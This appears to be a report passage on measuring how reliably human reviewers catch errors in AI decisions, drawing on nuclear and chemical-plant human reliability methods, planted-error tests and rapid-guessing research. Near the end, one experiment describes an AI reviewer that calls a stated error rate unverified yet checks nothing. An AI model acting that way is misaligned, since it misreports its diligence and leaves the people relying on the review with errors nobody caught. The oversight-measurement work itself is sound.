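Losing two minutes doesn't take a real operator from failing one time in ten to failing every time. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn analysts not to rely on estimates so precise that a small change moves a case to another level. They also base the time required on an average operator, although people differ widely in how long they take to diagnose a problem. A cytology limit based on the median time per slide also ignores differences between people. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA,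 which avoids the sudden jump by comparing distributions of time. Older time-reliability curves for control-room diagnosis did this in a simpler way.

The definition of "time required" is more useful for AI review than the multipliers. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to allow enough time for a "systematic and thoughtful decision", which includes gathering information, thinking about it and getting any necessary permission, as well as choosing a course of action. By the same definition, the time required to review an insurance denial includes reading the relevant records as well as signing. Analysts can't credit an operator with having plenty of time unless they have specifically estimated how much time the diagnosis needs.

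People can fail even when they have plenty of time. Whaley and colleagues suggest never setting the probability of a single human failure below 1 in 100,000, because below that the chance that the operator has a heart attack starts to matter. They also point to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had many hours and still made mistakes.

### The first minutes of a nuclear emergency

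ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for British nuclear inspectors, is meant to ensure that engineered systems can keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators to act. The guidance also considers actions that operators may take within the 30 minutes, so it doesn't completely rule out relying on them.

American regulators have found it harder to agree on a number. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the search for a time criterion to 1978, when some plants relied on operators to respond to certain emergencies. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests that an operator's action had to pass before a safety analysis could count on it. If the action failed, the designer had to automate it or change the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*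 describes these tests as simple rules with conservative margins, for use early in a plant's design.

In 1995 NRC staff proposed endorsing the standard's 1994 edition, but the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety advised against it because the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. So the rule that operators need a minimum time was better established than the specific number of minutes, much as cytology's cap of 100 slides was in force before anyone had tested it rigorously. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate, track and document the time that operators' actions require.

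### Who has to prove that the time is enough?

Plant owners sometimes counted on their operators for more than they could justify. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned of a recent increase in changes that relied on people instead of automatic systems, or that altered how quickly people had to act.

At Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey, safety systems respond to a pipe leak by pumping cooling water from a storage tank. Operators have to help switch the pumps to recirculated water before the tank runs too low. The switch involved more than ten manual actions, and in 1996 the owner introduced a procedure that assumed operators had 11.3 minutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the owner lacked adequate evidence that this was enough in the worst case, when a particular valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so the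 timed exercises didn't include the extra steps it would require. The owner's analysis also ignored mistakes that could slow the crew down.

The owner had to justify the claim that the crew would succeed, so the NRC did not have to show that they would fail. Barrett and colleagues put the same burden of proof on DeepMind when they rejected its reliance on human oversight.

An organisation could easily repeat the Salem owner's mistake in AI review. If 98% of the items in a queue are correct, the average review time mostly measures how long it takes to approve a correct item. Rejecting a wrong item can take longer, because the reviewer may need to open another document, confirm the error and write a reason. To find out whether its reviewers have enough time, the organisation should time them on wrong items, including difficult ones.

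Tests at Prairie Island, a plant in Minnesota, showed that an emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake when the river was low. The owner planned for operators to shut off less important uses of water, and assumed they would have time because a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would remain available for at least an hour. NRC took enforcement action. An organisation would make a similar mistake if its safety analysis assumed that reviewers spend the five minutes per item recommended in the written procedure, while their quota leaves 72 seconds.

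NRC asks for more proof when a failure could do more harm. It accepted a change that gave operators more steps when taking samples after an accident, partly because mistakes in those steps would have a negligible effect on the accident's consequences. An organisation could similarly ask for less evidence about the review of music recommendations than about the review of benefit refusals.

### Alarms in chemical plants

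Chemical engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate how well the barriers between a fault and an accident work. The analyst estimates the probability that each independent barrier will fail when needed, then multiplies these probabilities together. An alarm and the operator's response to it can count as one barrier.

According to HSE, the British safety regulator, analysts typically assume that an operator who must act on demand in a well-designed system has a 0.1 probability of failing. HSE allows a different figure where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them. If a fault that could rupture a tank occurs once every ten years and there are no other barriers, an analyst who counts on the operator expects one rupture a century instead of one a decade.

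Safety engineers credit an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer only if the operator has enough time between the alarm and the point at which nothing can prevent the accident. According to *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, sites typically require at least 10 to 15 minutes if the operator can respond from the control room, and possibly much longer if someone has to go out into the plant. Each site sets the minimum in its own procedures, so the range is common practice, not law. The response may also not be credited if the site isn't continuously staffed or if the operator is busy with other critical work, such as unloading a tanker.

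That last condition matters because operators are almost always doing other tasks when an alarm goes off, as Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) points out. ("IPL" stands for independent protection layer.) An analyst who times a response in isolation will therefore get too short a figure, and so will someone who times a caseworker on a single file in a quiet room.

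Having enough time doesn't guarantee credit for an operator's response either. Process Improvement Institute's *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) gives an example in which operators must switch storage tanks before one runs low. An alarm gives them more than 60 minutes, but the analysis still lists the response only as a possible layer, "if action of the operator is quick enough", and recommends describing it in a trouble-shooting guide. It gives no credit to another level alarm, because the operator's failure to act on that level reading caused the problem.

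Engineers still disagree about how much to trust operators. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that many safety practitioners struggle to decide how much credit to give an alarm, and that some are very conservative. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) compares ways to validate operators' responses, including expert judgement based on how often they practise trouble-shooting. Such judgement is weaker evidence than a timed test, but it may be all a small plant has.

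### A checker who relies on the first person's work

Most reviewers of AI decisions are checking someone else's work, not responding to an alarm as an operator does. Swain and Guttmann's handbook for Sandia National Lab has a separate table of the probabilities that a checker will fail to detect errors. A safety analyst who follows it can't assume that a second person's sign-off will catch every error.

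The handbook also models dependence, in which failure at one task makes failure at the next more likely. The table below shows how a checker's chance of missing an error rises with dependence, where N is the chance for a fully independent checker. The last two columns use an illustrative N of 0.1 and the earlier example of 200 wrong decisions.

| Dependence on the first person's work | Chance of missing the error | With N = 0.1 | Errors that get through, out of 200 |
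|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.15 | 29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 46 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 110 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 200 |

Under high dependence, even a checker who would never miss an error working independently misses half of them. Under complete dependence, analysts give the check no credit. The five levels are a convention for expressing judgements, so the 0.55 is not a measurement.

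Whaley and colleagues explain that Swain and Guttmann treated dependence as normal between closely linked steps, so analysts have to justify any claim that two steps are independent. SPAR-H reverses this presumption for larger tasks, such as two separate responses to the same accident. Review of AI output is closer to the linked steps, because the reviewer checks a particular answer, often on the screen that displays it. Whaley and colleagues also associate dependence with conditions that are common in review queues, including heavy workload, a lack of feedback and a situation that resembles one the person has met many times. Information from another source can break the dependence, which is a good reason to make reviewers open the original evidence as well as the AI's summary.

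Human Reliability Associates (2024) distinguish an independent double check, where two people verify the information separately, from a "primed" one, where the second person knows what the first found. A reviewer who sees the AI's proposed decision before looking at the file is doing a primed check. Human Reliability Associates also cite a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking medication led to fewer errors than single-checking. Watson and Sides found that companies in high-hazard industries rely on two-person and independent checks, and sometimes claim credit for them in safety cases, despite a lack of evidence that they work.

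A shortage of time probably makes dependence worse. Chemical Processing's *Check for human errors* recommends treating lack of time as a significant cause of inadequate checking. A hurried reviewer may read only the AI's summary and so have no independent basis for checking the AI's decision.

### Which parts apply to AI review?

The error rates that safety engineers use for operators don't carry over to people reviewing AI decisions. An operator who hears an alarm knows that something is wrong and usually has a written procedure to follow. A reviewer makes thousands of small judgements, with no signal when a decision is wrong. SPAR-H's base figure of 0.01 for diagnosis would imply that a reviewer with enough time catches 99% of errors. In the chest X-ray experiment by Oestmann and colleagues, observers with unlimited time missed 26% of subtle cancers, so even HSE's figure of 0.1 would be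 too optimistic for them.

Safety engineers' thresholds in minutes don't suit the review of AI decisions, because the time needed varies so much between decisions. SPAR-H gives extra credit for diagnosis only when more than 30 minutes are available, so a reviewer with 72 seconds per item could never get it, however easy the item.

The sharp cut-off is also cruder for review than for a plant. An operator who completes half the steps of an emergency procedure may not have prevented anything, but a reviewer who reads half a file may find half its errors. On the illustrative time-accuracy curve, a 30-second review has a catch rate of 44%, well short of the ceiling. A safety analyst could reasonably give partial credit for a short review if the organisation has measured its catch rate. Without a measurement, zero is the safer assumption, because a very short review may be no better than rubber-stamping.

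The burden of proof does apply to AI review, and it should be easier to meet there than in a power plant. Nuclear crews almost never face the emergencies that safety analysts worry about, so their employers have to rely on simulators and expert judgement. An organisation that uses AI can plant known errors among the decisions under review and measure its reviewers' catch rate within days, so it has little excuse for borrowing a failure probability from a nuclear handbook.

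The refusal to count on a person who has too little time also applies to human review of AI decisions, but it should lead to a different remedy. In a plant, physics largely determines how long the operator has, so when that is too short, engineers have to automate the response or redesign the system. In a review queue, the employer usually sets the time and can lengthen it by lowering the quota or holding back decisions until someone has checked them.

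## How can a minimum review time be derived?

Planted errors can also show the minimum review time, which is how long a review must last before it can receive any reliability credit. Deriving it takes six steps, starting from the safety claim, because an organisation that starts from its current quota has a strong incentive to conclude that the quota leaves enough time.

### Step 1: State the catch rate that the safety argument claims

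The claim should follow from the number of errors the organisation can accept. If N decisions contain a share p of errors and at most E may get through, the catch rate has to be at least

$$c = 1 - \frac{E}{N \times p}$$

If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and at most 40 errors may remain after review, the claim is that reviewers catch at least 80% of the errors. The claim should also specify which kinds of error it covers and what share of correct decisions reviewers may stop.

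Working backwards from the workload gives a different answer. On the illustrative time-accuracy curve, reviewers with a quota of 50 items an hour catch 68% of errors, so they miss 64 errors. That may be acceptable, but someone should make that decision deliberately.

Costs can help with that decision. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses search theory to work out how long a person should check AI output if the aim is to waste as little time as possible overall, including the time other people spend repairing errors that got through. In this report's notation, the best checking time is

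$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{p\,(K - R)}{\tau}$$

Here τ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, K is the time lost if an error gets through, and R is the time it takes to repair an error the checker finds. In Lijo's example these are 5 minutes, 600 minutes and 10 minutes. If 2% of items are wrong, the best checking time is 4.3 minutes, which catches 58% of errors. If 10% are wrong, it is 12.3 minutes, which catches 92%. The formula includes no dead time and no ceiling. It also counts only minutes, which leaves out most of the harm of a wrongly refused benefit, so in that case the organisation should claim and deliver more than the formula suggests.

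### Step 2: Build a lower bound from the task

Simple arithmetic can rule out some quotas before anyone runs an experiment. A reviewer has to read the item, find the matching facts in the evidence, compare them and decide, so a full examination takes at least

$$t_{\text{bound}} = \frac{W}{r} + n\,(f + k) + m$$

W is the number of words, r is the reading speed, and n is the number of facts to check. For each fact, f is the time to find it and k is the time to compare it. The time to decide is m. Finding the right line in an open document counts as effective review time, but waiting for the document to load is overhead.

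Sometimes reading time alone is enough to rule out a quota. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 600-word document takes 151 seconds, but a quota of 50 documents an hour leaves 72 seconds for each, or 52 after overhead. Reading every word in 52 seconds would require 692 words a minute. By the psychologist Ronald Carver's estimates, which Brysbaert summarises, people skim for ideas at about 450 words a minute and scan for a particular word at about 650.

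In 52 seconds, a reviewer reading at an ordinary pace covers 206 words, about a third of the document. If errors are equally likely anywhere in the text, and a reviewer must read the passage containing an error to recognise it, the catch rate can't exceed 34%. A safety argument that claims 80% for these documents can therefore be rejected without testing reviewers on planted errors.

Even 238 words a minute is probably too fast for checking. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives 120 to 206 seconds for the document. Brysbaert also left out studies of proofreading, which resembles review more than ordinary reading does. Some older speed tests he describes are closer to review, because readers had to mark an out-of-place word near the end of each paragraph. Students read about 309 words a minute on primary-school passages, but two groups given college-level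 passages read only 154 and 130. At those lower speeds, 600 words take about four to four and a half minutes. The researcher Tinker objected that the harder tests made readers trade speed for accuracy. That is a fair objection to a test of reading speed, but reviewers of AI decisions face the same trade-off.

Reviewers don't always need to read everything. If a system can make errors only in the income section of a benefits file, the organisation can count just the words in that section, but its safety claim then covers only errors there. Meeting the minimum review time doesn't show that reviewers have enough time, since a person can read all 600 words and still miss an error.

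### Step 3: Measure the catch rate at assigned times

The next step is to plant errors in the review queue and give each one a randomly chosen time limit, so that hard items don't tend to get more time than easy ones.

Experimenters have already assigned time limits to people who use AI advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), one group of 95 participants made predictions with an AI's help and had either 10 or 25 seconds for each, chosen at random. The limit stayed the same for five trials at a time, because rapid switching would probably have affected accuracy. The second experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* instead kept each participant either under time pressure or free of it throughout. This avoids switching but takes more people, because differences between participants add noise to the comparison. An organisation with a small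 team would do better to switch limits between half-days.

The time limits should cover the whole curve. For the illustrative reviewer, a sensible set would be 8, 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds, which give catch rates of 0%, 14%, 44%, 73%, 88% and 90%. The shortest limit tests for dead time, and the longest measures the ceiling on the catch rate. With 100 planted errors and 100 correct items at each limit, the test takes about 33 hours including overhead, less than one reviewer's working week.

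In that version of the test, half of all items are wrong, and people search harder when errors are common, so the results would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Mixing the planted errors into the ordinary queue at roughly the usual error rate avoids this, but the test then takes weeks. The time limits must also apply to real decisions, or reviewers would recognise a planted item by its timer. Someone then has to recheck the real decisions that got only eight seconds.

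Some reviewers will decide before their time is up, but an analyst should still count those items under the limit the software assigned. Moving a 60-second item into the 20-second group because the reviewer finished early would let item difficulty affect the comparison again.

The analyst then fits the curve. If reviewers catch k of the n errors planted at time t, the best values of a, d and τ are those that maximise

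$$\sum_t \Big[ k_t \ln P(t) + (n_t - k_t) \ln\big(1 - P(t)\big) \Big]$$

Maximum likelihood fitting picks the curve that makes the observed catches most probable, but a few data points can leave a lot of doubt about that curve. Lijo had an AI model check company figures with a budget of 0, 1, 3 or 9 lookups, and planted 25 errors at each budget. The model caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of them. An exponential curve with a constant of 3.1 lookups fitted slightly better than a straight line. But it predicts 28%, 62% and 95% at 1, 3 and 9 lookups, so it is 14 points too high at three lookups. With only 25 errors per budget, the margin of error at that point is about 20 points either way, so chance could account for the gap. The model caught everything with nine lookups because they covered every line, whereas an exponential curve never quite reaches its ceiling.

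A test of human reviewers would have the same statistical problem, although the experiment is not direct evidence about people. An organisation should trust the measured rate at each time it tested, use the curve cautiously between those times and not extend it beyond them.

### Step 4: Set two thresholds

One possible minimum is the information threshold, the review time below which the catch rate doesn't exceed the false alarm rate. If reviewers reject 5% of wrong items and 5% of correct ones, their rejections provide no information about which items are wrong. If the false alarm rate is 5% at every speed, the illustrative reviewer passes this threshold at 11.7 seconds.

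A real test can't locate the threshold that precisely. At 12 seconds the illustrative catch rate is 5.8%, which no test of ordinary size could distinguish from 5%. At 15 seconds the catch rate is 14%, and in a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct items, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. The organisation would reasonably set its information threshold at 15 seconds, the shortest time at which the test showed a difference.

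The other threshold depends on the claim. The claim threshold is the time at which reviewers reach the catch rate in the safety argument:

$$t_c = d + \tau \ln\frac{a}{a - c}$$

On the illustrative curve, with 20 seconds of overhead per item, this gives:

| Claimed catch rate | Effective review time needed | Highest quota that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.3 s | 66 items an hour |
| 80% | 75.9 s | 37 |
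| 85% | 96.7 s | 30 |
| 89% | 145 s | 21 |
| 90% | never reached | none |

Reviewers cannot reach 90% under any quota, because 90% is a limit they only approach as the time per item increases. Going from 80% to 89% nearly doubles the review time. An organisation that claims 90% has to either give its reviewers better evidence, tools or training, or withdraw the claim.

An 80% claim requires at least 75.9 seconds per review, and a 40-second review can't be credited with any part of the 80%. The organisation could have made a more modest claim for 40-second reviews, but only by stating it in advance and testing it. It can't support any claim for reviews below the information threshold.

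The claim threshold can be shorter than the reading bound. If reviewers appear to catch 80% of errors in 76 seconds when a document takes 151 seconds to read, they may have learned where to look, or the planted errors may be too easy to spot. The organisation should find out which before it adopts the shorter time.

### Step 5: Claim only what the test supports

Reviewers who catch 14 of 14 planted errors have not shown that they catch everything. If their true catch rate were 80%, they would still get all 14 about 4% of the time. When reviewers catch all n planted errors, the lowest true rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

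$$c_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

So 14 out of 14 supports a claimed detection rate of 80%, and 29 out of 29 supports 90%. Lijo uses the same statistics to calculate how many error-free drafts an organisation must audit before it can stop checking an AI system. The number is roughly three divided by the error rate the organisation is willing to accept. Applied to miss rates of 20% and 10%, this rule gives 15 and 30, close to the exact 14 and 29.

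A test that allows some misses needs more planted errors:

| Errors missed | Planted errors needed to support 80% | Planted errors needed to support 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |

The organisation has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If it keeps planting errors until its reviewers catch 14 in a row, almost any team will eventually do so.

Small tests take little effort, but good reviewers often fail them. A team that catches 90% of errors will catch all 14 errors in a 14-error test only 23% of the time. A larger test doesn't help a team whose true rate equals the claimed rate. If reviewers catch exactly 80% of errors at 75.9 seconds per item, a test at that time will fail to support the 80% claim about 19 times in 20, whatever its size.

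The working minimum therefore has to be longer than the claim threshold. With 400 planted errors, reviewers must catch at least 334, or 83.5%, to support a claim of 80%. If they have 96.7 seconds per item, which gives a true catch rate of 85% on the illustrative curve, they will reach 334 about four times in five. The extra 21 seconds per item needed to demonstrate the claim lower the highest quota from 37 items an hour to 30.

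The confidence formula also assumes that the planted errors are a fair sample of the real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this with 12 AI models that reviewed hardware designs. The models missed 28 of 504 bugs that AI had introduced while writing the designs, but 9 of 504 bugs that the researchers made by changing a single operation in the same designs. An AI system's own bug is less visible than a swapped operator because it is part of code that the system generated to look right. If human reviewers also missed real errors at three times the rate of planted ones, a team that missed 10% in the test would miss 30% in practice, so it would catch 70% of errors rather than 90%. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for people, which is a further reason to plant copies of the system's own mistakes.

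Faulty test items can bias the result the other way. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source. Those apparent misses all came from three defective test items, and nine of the 12 models missed nothing on the rest. Someone with plenty of time should therefore confirm that each planted error is really an error.

The variety of planted errors also matters. In Lijo's experiment, the model caught 89% of the errors in which a figure was copied from another company, and between 44% and 67% of each other kind. Catching fourteen errors of the easiest kind would support a claim about that kind only.

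### Step 6: Give no credit to items below the minimum

The analyst should apply the minimum to each item. If a share s of the items received at least the minimum time, and the test supports a catch rate of c for those, the review as a whole earns

$$C = s \times c$$

Suppose 70% of the 10,000 decisions got the required time and the supported rate is 80%. The review can then be credited with catching 56% of the errors (70% of 80%), so the analyst should expect 88 errors to get through instead of 40. This assumes that the hurried items, which are 30% of the decisions, contain no more than 30% of the errors. The organisation can check this by having someone re-examine a sample of the hurried items without a time limit.

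Catching an error in three seconds is still useful, but the analyst gives such a quick review zero credit because they can't count on the next error being caught that way.

An average hides the reviews that are too short to count. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes monitoring the median review time against the time available for the decision. This is a useful warning sign, but the median can be above the minimum while almost half the reviews fall below it. Under the per-item rule, the uneven reviewer in the earlier example, who spent two seconds on half the items, gets credit only for the other half.

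Lijo's experiment is an extreme example of a misleading average. When he told the AI model the true error rate, its average number of lookups rose steadily with that rate, but 96% of individual reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At a stated error rate of 5%, 54% of reviews used all nine, so the average would be about five, a number that almost no review used. An AI model that follows the costs in its instructions may be more prone to this than a person, but human reviews can split in the same way.

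### How examiners of students decide that an answer was a guess

Educational testing has a well-studied precedent for ignoring answers that come too fast. Computers record how long each student spends on each question, and researchers treat answers faster than a threshold as guesses. In the 1990s they saw such guessing at the end of high-stakes tests, when students ran out of time. Wise and Kong (2005) found it throughout low-stakes tests, where students had no time pressure but little reason to try. These fast answers are right about as often as random ones. *Rapid‐guessing behavior* (Wise, 2017) reports that very short response times indicate disengagement whether the stakes are high or low. A two-second approval of an AI decision is equally uninformative whether the reviewer is rushing to meet a quota or bored.

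Researchers disagree about where to set the threshold. A common rule, which *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses, sets it at 10% of the average time students take on the question, up to a maximum of ten seconds. The rule is deliberately lenient so that it rarely discards a genuine answer. It would be a poor rule for AI review, where the quota determines the average time, because raising the quota would lower the threshold. At 50 items an hour, with an average of 52 seconds per item for the evidence, the threshold would be 5.2 seconds. If the employer doubled the quota, the average would fall to 16 seconds and the threshold to 1.6 seconds.

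Other methods look for a fast group and a slow group of answers in the data and put the threshold between them. This could separate batch approvals from reviews in which somebody opened the file, but it can't show that the slower reviews catch errors. If everyone on a team hurries, there may be only one group, and the method would find no threshold.

The cumulative proportion method is closer to the information threshold. It finds the time at which the share of correct answers, among all answers given up to then, rises above the level of guessing (25% for a question with four options). In AI review, most items are correct even if nobody checks them, so the analyst has to compare the catch rate with the false alarm rate instead.

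Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, compared five methods for identifying rapid guesses on simulated answers, where they knew which were guesses. The cumulative proportion method produced a threshold that looked usable in 13.6% of the simulated cases that contained no guessing. This happened mostly with harder questions, which able students answered quickly and correctly while weaker students took longer and did worse, so accuracy fell as time increased. Logs of AI review can produce a similarly misleading threshold when strong reviewers are also fast, which is another reason to assign review times at random.

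In the simulation, even the best possible time threshold misclassified about 6% of all answers when a tenth of them came from students who glanced at the question before guessing. Nearly all of these errors were guesses that passed as genuine answers, and they made up more than half of all the guesses. The simulated questions took only about two seconds to answer, so the percentages don't apply to reviewing a benefits file. But a reviewer who opens a file, looks at it for a while and approves it without checking anything could pass a time threshold in the same way.

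Once they have a threshold, test designers can score the remaining answers with the effort-moderated model, which Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced. As *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* sets it out, the chance that student i answers question j correctly is

$$P_{ij} = F_{ij}\left[c_j + (1-c_j)\frac{e^{a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}{1+e^{a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}\right] + (1-F_{ij})\,\frac{1}{h_j}$$

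F is 1 if the student took long enough and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets rises with the student's ability θ. In it, a is how sharply the question separates students, b is how difficult it is, and c is how often a weak student gets it right. If F is 0, the chance of a correct answer is one divided by the number of options, h, whatever the student's ability. A fast answer therefore has no effect on the estimate of the student's ability, even if it is right.

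The per-item credit rule has the same structure, with zero in place of the chance of a lucky guess. The approach seems to work in educational testing. *Modeling student test-taking motivation in the context of an adaptive achievement test* (2015) found that unmotivated students behaved as the effort-moderated model predicts, not as several rival models do, and that the model's scores were more accurate than ordinary scores. However, a test designer can discard a rapid guess and estimate the student's ability from the other answers, whereas a hurried approval leaves a decision that nobody has checked.

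### Fast experts and quick impressions

A uniform minimum may slow the best reviewers for no benefit. A hypothetical expert with a dead time of five seconds and a time constant of 15 seconds reaches 80% in 38 seconds, half the time the illustrative reviewer needs. Patent examiners also find legitimate shortcuts as they gain experience.

The organisation can let people earn a shorter personal minimum, as cytology laboratories are supposed to set personal limits. But some people will do well on a short test by luck. Lijo worked through this problem for tasks given to an AI model, and the arithmetic is the same for people. If everyone's true catch rate is 80% and each person faces ten planted errors, about 38% of people will catch nine or more, and that group will average 93%. The organisation should therefore retest the high scorers on fresh errors and use only the second result to decide whose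 minimum to shorten.

Quick impressions are a different challenge, because radiologists can sense that a mammogram is abnormal in half a second. A review that short can carry information, and the procedure allows for that. If the catch rate exceeds the false alarm rate at two seconds, the information threshold is two seconds or less. The claim threshold changes much less. With an immediate catch rate of g, it becomes

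$$t_c = d + \tau \ln\frac{a-g}{a-c}$$

An immediate catch rate of 10% shortens the illustrative minimum by 3.5 seconds, from 34.3 to 30.8 for a 50% claim and from 75.9 to 72.4 for an 80% claim.

### Items that differ in difficulty

If a queue mixes easy and hard cases, a single minimum review time can meet a target catch rate on average but fall far short of it on the hard cases. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and catch rates follow the two illustrative curves used earlier. After about 35 seconds per item, reviewers catch 50% of all errors, including 77% of the easy ones but only 24% of the hard ones. They would need 85 seconds to catch half of the hard errors, and they would never catch more than 70% of them.

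The remedy is to set a minimum for each type of item, using features that the software can measure before the review begins, such as the number of words or the number of documents to compare. The reading bound already increases with length. A reviewer's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide, because an item with a well-hidden error looks easy. Like the cap in cytology, the minimum must not be used as a performance target, or managers may come to expect every item to be reviewed in the minimum time of, say, 35 seconds.

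### AI summaries

Better tools can shorten the time a review needs, and an old minimum would then waste reviewers' time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking whether the paperwork in debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With the assistant, their average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their time per requirement fell by more than 25%. These gains put reviewers on a better curve of accuracy against time, so an organisation using the assistant could justify a shorter minimum.

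AI help doesn't always save reading time. In the pilot described in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, physicians who were given AI-drafted replies to patients' messages spent longer reading, perhaps because they had to read both the message and the draft. Their time spent replying didn't change. A reviewer who has to check a summary against its source also has to read both texts.

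The danger is that reviewers read only the summary. A 100-word summary of a 600-word document takes 25 seconds to read instead of 151, but the time saved is useful only if the summary contains what the reviewer needs. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, surgical staff rated AI summaries of 62 patients' records. They scored accuracy highly in 84% of cases but gave 45% a negative score for leaving out relevant information. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that omissions may also be particularly hard to catch.

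A reviewer who reads only a summary can't catch errors that depend on information it omits, however long they spend on it. If 30% of a system's errors are invisible in its summaries, that reviewer can catch at most 70%. An organisation that introduces summaries therefore needs to repeat the test with them, and some of the planted errors should be visible only in the source.

### Reviewers who wait out the clock

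Reviewers who know the minimum can leave an item open until the time has passed, just as they can fake a time log. Keeping the minimum secret won't work for long if items reviewed too quickly keep being returned, because reviewers can work it out from those returns. Lowering a quota that conflicts with the minimum removes one reason to cheat, because reviewers can meet both only by leaving several files open at once.

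Planted errors can reveal whether reviewers are just waiting for the minimum time to pass. On the illustrative curve, reviews that last 76 to 86 seconds should catch 80% to 83% of errors. If the software planted 40 errors in reviews of that length, the curve predicts that reviewers would catch at least 32. If they caught only 20, many of them probably spent the time waiting. An outdated curve could also explain the gap, so an organisation should check what the reviewers opened before it accuses anyone.

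Reviewers acting in good faith can also waste the time because they expect to find no errors. Lijo told his AI model that 3% of drafts contained errors when the true rate was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model's output described the 3% figure as unverified, but the model checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error.

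People may respond to warnings better than this model did, but giving them more time can't make them open the evidence. A minimum review time is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reliability credit. An item earns credit only if it received the minimum time and reviewers working at that pace catch the claimed share of newly planted errors.

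## When there is too much to review, is it better to check everything briefly or a part properly?

A minimum review time determines how many reviewers an organisation needs. Suppose it makes 100,000 AI decisions a day and claims that its reviewers catch half the errors, which takes 34.3 seconds per item on the illustrative time-accuracy curve. If each reviewer has 6.5 productive hours a day, the number of reviewers is

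$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 34.3}{6.5 \times 3{,}600} \approx 146.6$$

so the organisation needs 147. This is the capacity condition from Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow*, V × L ≤ C (items times review time per item, against reviewer time available), solved for the smallest C that satisfies it.

Including 20 seconds of overhead per item raises the number of reviewers the organisation needs to 233 on duty, or about 325 on the payroll if decisions arrive seven days a week and each person works five. Half the errors would still get through. An organisation with only 60 reviewers has 14 seconds for each decision, which is less than the overhead alone.

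### Hiring against compound growth

Hiring solves the problem only if the load stops growing or the workforce keeps pace with it. Naito assumes that load grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount, a share a of the original capacity. If capacity starts at s times the load, the load overtakes it after t* years, where

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s + \ln(1 + a\,t^*)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

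The time until a shortage grows only with the logarithm of spare capacity and hiring, so large increases in either delay it only a little. If load grows 30% a year and there is no further hiring, doubling capacity postpones the shortage by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. An organisation that needs 147 reviewers today and employs 294 would therefore run short after 2.6 years. If it hired 50 more every year, it would run short after about five years, when it would need some 545 reviewers. Lowering the growth rate is more effective. At 15% growth, the 294 reviewers would be enough for five years without any hiring.

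A more accurate AI system doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors, because people may use it more. If it makes three times as many decisions at half the error rate, it makes one and a half times as many errors.

Naito calls his capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has fitted it to an institution's records. His result about growth is simple algebra, but it assumes that load grows faster than capacity, so if the workforce also grows by a percentage each year, load must grow by a higher percentage to overtake it. He limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and scientific papers, and excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where volume follows the number of patients. A benefits office is more like the diagnosis case, since AI doesn't create claimants. Software development is more like patents. At the company that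 told its developers to double their output, the number of code changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers.

### What overloaded staff do

People tend to speed up when their queue grows. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) measured this at an American teaching hospital in two very different jobs: moving patients around the building (about 17,000 trips) and caring for 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients.

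When the load on the transporters rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time. In surgery, a 10% higher load was associated with stays about 20% (more than two days) shorter. The size of the surgery effect is uncertain, since it was less than a third as large when the analysis left out the earlier strain on the unit.

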